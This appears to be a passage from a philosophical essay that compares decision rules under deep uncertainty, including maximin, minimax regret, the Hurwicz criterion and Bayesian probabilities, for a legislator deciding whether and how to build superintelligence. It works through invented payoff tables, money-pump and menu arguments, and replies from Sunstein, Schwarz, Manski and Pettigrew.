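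The best defence is that the refuge works as a hedge. It helps in the one state where building slowly ends in extinction, which removes the reason for refusing to build slowly, but it does nothing for a ban in the two states where a ban does badly. Similarly, a person with savings can reasonably take a job that she would have refused without them. On this view, comparing the options one state at a time misses how the refuge complements building slowly.

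The comparison with savings is weaker than it looks. An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so savings change how much a loss of income matters to the decision maker. The payoffs in the table already allow for this, because they are based on which gambles on survival she would accept at known odds. A defender of maximin therefore needs a further kind of caution that applies only to unknown odds. This attitude is coherent, and people show it when they avoid Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix of colors.

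The example counts against maximin mainly for a practical reason. Maximin's recommendation changes once the refuge is worth more than 30 points, so a legislator using it has to know about every background programme and danger that might shift the worst state. A legislator using minimax regret can ignore any that affect all the policies equally.

### Giving up a condition when the choice happens once

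The conditions do not all matter equally when one outcome is extinction and nobody can repeat the choice.

One argument for respecting the order of options is that people who break it can lose money. Gustafsson explains the standard argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will trade A for C and C for B, then pay a small sum to trade B for A. She ends up where she started, with less money. Using minimax regret to compare options two at a time can produce this cycle. But humanity would choose only once whether to risk extinction by building superintelligence, and no trader could lead it through such a series of trades.

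That makes the menu problem less serious for minimax regret but doesn't remove it. Legislatures often settle a question by voting on two proposals at a time, with the winner facing the next. If every member used minimax regret on each pair, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the result. The rule is safer when the legislature compares all the feasible policies at once, although people disagree about which AI policies are feasible.

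Some changes to the available options should affect the choice. If a rival government unexpectedly offers to sign a treaty, the offer adds an option and also suggests that the rival would show restraint. A legislator who then changes her mind between two older proposals is responding to that evidence and has not broken the condition in any troubling way.

The equal-probabilities rule breaks the duplicates condition, but this does little harm if the decision maker can judge how the evidence bears on each state. If she cannot, making the decision only once worsens the problem, because errors cannot average out over later decisions.

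Giving up the condition on equal additions, as maximin does, is easier to explain to the public than either of these, since a refuge that lets people survive does change what is at stake. That condition is therefore probably the best one to give up for someone who can make no judgement about likelihood. For someone who can make even a rough judgement, it is better to give up the condition on duplicates. The Hurwicz criterion is the worst choice, because it breaks the condition on equal additions and ignores every state between the best and the worst. It also breaks the halfway condition, though a government that will not toss a coin over human survival loses little by rejecting that.

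This comparison covers only the conditions. A legislator who accepts how maximin treats refuges may still reject the rule because of what would be lost under a ban.

### Choosing the rule to fit the situation

Sunstein would use maximin only where it suits the problem. He thinks the decision should depend largely on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what exactly the decision maker would lose by avoiding it. He compares an option ranging from −5 to 10 with one ranging from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first, which is 1 point better in the worst case and 5 points worse in the best.

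He calls this a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities and argues that regulators can often answer both questions even when they don't know how likely the outcomes are. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case costs little.

Sunstein's first question is puzzling if the numbers are cardinal payoffs. On such a scale, the gap between −5 and −6 is by definition a fifth of the gap between 10 and 15, so the smaller gap cannot be the difference between life and death while the larger one is trivial. The question makes sense if the numbers are dollars or some other measure that has not yet been converted into payoffs, and asking it is then a way to convert them.

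Once the payoffs are right, comparing the gaps does involve a judgement about likelihood. If one of the two cases must occur, gaining 5 is worth risking 1 only when the best case has more than a one-in-six chance. A regulator who calls the extra loss unimportant is in effect assuming that the worst case is at most five times as likely as the best, which is a much weaker assumption than a precise probability. For Sunstein's $2 billion technology, the best case needs a chance of only about 0.5%, which few regulators would hesitate to assume.

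His questions therefore work well when the gaps are very unequal. They help less in the worked table, where building slowly beats a ban only if "unsafe however built" has a probability below 62.5%, and informed people disagree about whether it does. The table also fails his test for maximin, because the possible gains differ widely.

Sunstein recognises that some cases are hard in this way, and writes that no simple rule covers them and that decision theory cannot supply the judgement they require. He calls his closing paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. He still thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he says, "so be it". His questions don't establish this conclusion, which is closer to a statement of how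 cautious he thinks a society should be.

Milnor's result also applies to choosing a rule to suit each situation. A procedure that selects a rule based on the table and applies it is itself a rule for ranking the options in every table, so it must break at least one of the ten conditions.

### Voting among the rules

A legislator who is unsure which rule is right might choose the policy that most of the rules favour. This method can fail even with three rules and three policies. The payoffs below are invented, and the Hurwicz scores use an optimism weight of 0.25.

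| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Maximin score | Hurwicz score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32 | 92 | 2 | 2 | 24.5 | 42 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 14 | 14 | 23 | 38 |
| R | 20 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 26 | 36 |

The Hurwicz criterion and the average both rank P above Q. Maximin and the average rank Q above R. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion rank R above P. Every policy loses to another by two votes to one, so a majority vote among the three rules doesn't pick a winner. The result of any vote also depends on which rules are included. For example, someone could add leximin beside maximin, or count the Hurwicz criterion once for each of several optimism weights.

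She could also weight each rule's scores by her confidence in that rule and add them up. If she divides her confidence between maximin and equal probabilities, building slowly beats a ban in the worked table as long as her confidence in maximin is below about 44%. Unlike a vote, this method takes account of how strongly each rule favours a policy. But it needs scores on a common scale, and maximality and E-admissibility produce no scores. The weighted sum is also another rule, and it breaks the conditions on duplicates and equal additions.

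It is also odd to say that one cannot assign a probability to "unsafe however built" and then assign a 44% probability to maximin being the right rule. Evidence about AI might at least narrow the range for the first probability, but it is hard to say what evidence would bear on the second.

There is also a regress. If she needs a rule to choose between rules, she may doubt that rule too and need another. Adding the scores, taking a vote and following the most cautious rule are competing ways to choose between rules at the second level, and the same disagreement can return at the third.

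People can still make decisions despite the regress, because they can follow a rule without first using another rule to select it, much as they reason logically without first proving that logic is reliable. Because of the regress, however, any justification for a rule has to stop at some judgement about how to act, and being uncertain about the rules does not remove the need for that judgement. As with the optimism weight, a legislature should settle its rule before it knows which AI policy the rule would favour.

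### Whether the conflict is a reason to use probabilities

Bayesians instead argue that every rule in Milnor's comparison breaks a condition because it either does without probabilities or treats them as equal. Someone who has her own probabilities and maximises expected payoff gives up only the condition that the names of states do not matter, and she has good reason to, because she thinks some states are likelier than others. Splitting a state does not change her choice, since its probability is divided among the parts. Theorists in the 1950s proved a partial converse, that a rule that keeps several of the other conditions, including those about added options, equal additions and halfway mixtures, must always choose an option that is best under some fixed set of numerical probabilities.

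Schwarz uses Gustafsson's related theorem to argue that any minimally rational person can always assign probabilities. He grants that philosophers have disputed several of the conditions. Amartya Sen, for example, argued that a polite person's choices may depend on the menu. A guest might leave the last piece of cake but take a piece if there were two. Schwarz replies that the conflict remains for someone who cares only about immediate pleasure, not manners. He accepts giving equal probabilities to states when the evidence is neutral between them, but he counts this as adopting beliefs and acting on them, which is his own position.

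*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, an entry in the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum competition, goes further. It argues that payoffs get their meaning from how they combine with probabilities to produce choices. If so, someone who uses payoffs but refuses to maximise expected value has no basis for the numbers she uses.

This objection can be answered because the lotteries that fix a payoff scale have known odds. The score of 30 for a ban reflects how the legislator would choose between a ban and a gamble with a stated chance of extinction. She can maximise expected payoff when the odds are known and still refuse to invent odds for the state of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory combines the two attitudes without contradiction.

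The better reply to the Bayesian is Gilboa and Marinacci's point that such theorems do not determine which probability to have. A legislator who puts the chance of "unsafe however built" at 40% meets the conditions just as well as one who puts it at 70%, yet they vote for opposite policies. Manski calls the temptation to go further than the evidence allows the "lure of incredible certitude". He warns of "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions from different assumptions, and suggests that people are more likely to agree on conclusions from weak assumptions. He also objects that Friedman, who advised scientists to settle on one hypothesis even when the choice was partly arbitrary, never explained why they should.

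The economist Ken Binmore notes that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use his theory outside what he called a small world, roughly one where the decision maker can think through every possibility beforehand. Savage left unclear how complicated a world must be before it stops being small, and he gave no settled account of how to choose in a large one. A choice about machines more capable than any person is probably made in a large world.

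Bayesians also need a rule for ignorance. Evidence can revise a probability only if there is already one to revise, so someone has to choose the first probabilities without evidence, and she cannot do it by maximising expected value. In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Pettigrew says he studies such rules partly because he wants to use something like the Hurwicz criterion to explain how people select their first degrees of belief. If he is right, Bayesians still have to choose a rule, but at an earlier stage. That is harmless when evidence is plentiful, because people who start from different probabilities usually come to agree. Evidence about superintelligence is scarce, so the answer still depends heavily on the starting probabilities.

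Probabilities still have the clear advantage of keeping a long series of decisions consistent with each other, which matters to a government that will vote on AI safety research, licensing and exports for years. They help less with a single vote on whether to build a superintelligence, where legislators disagree about the probability itself.
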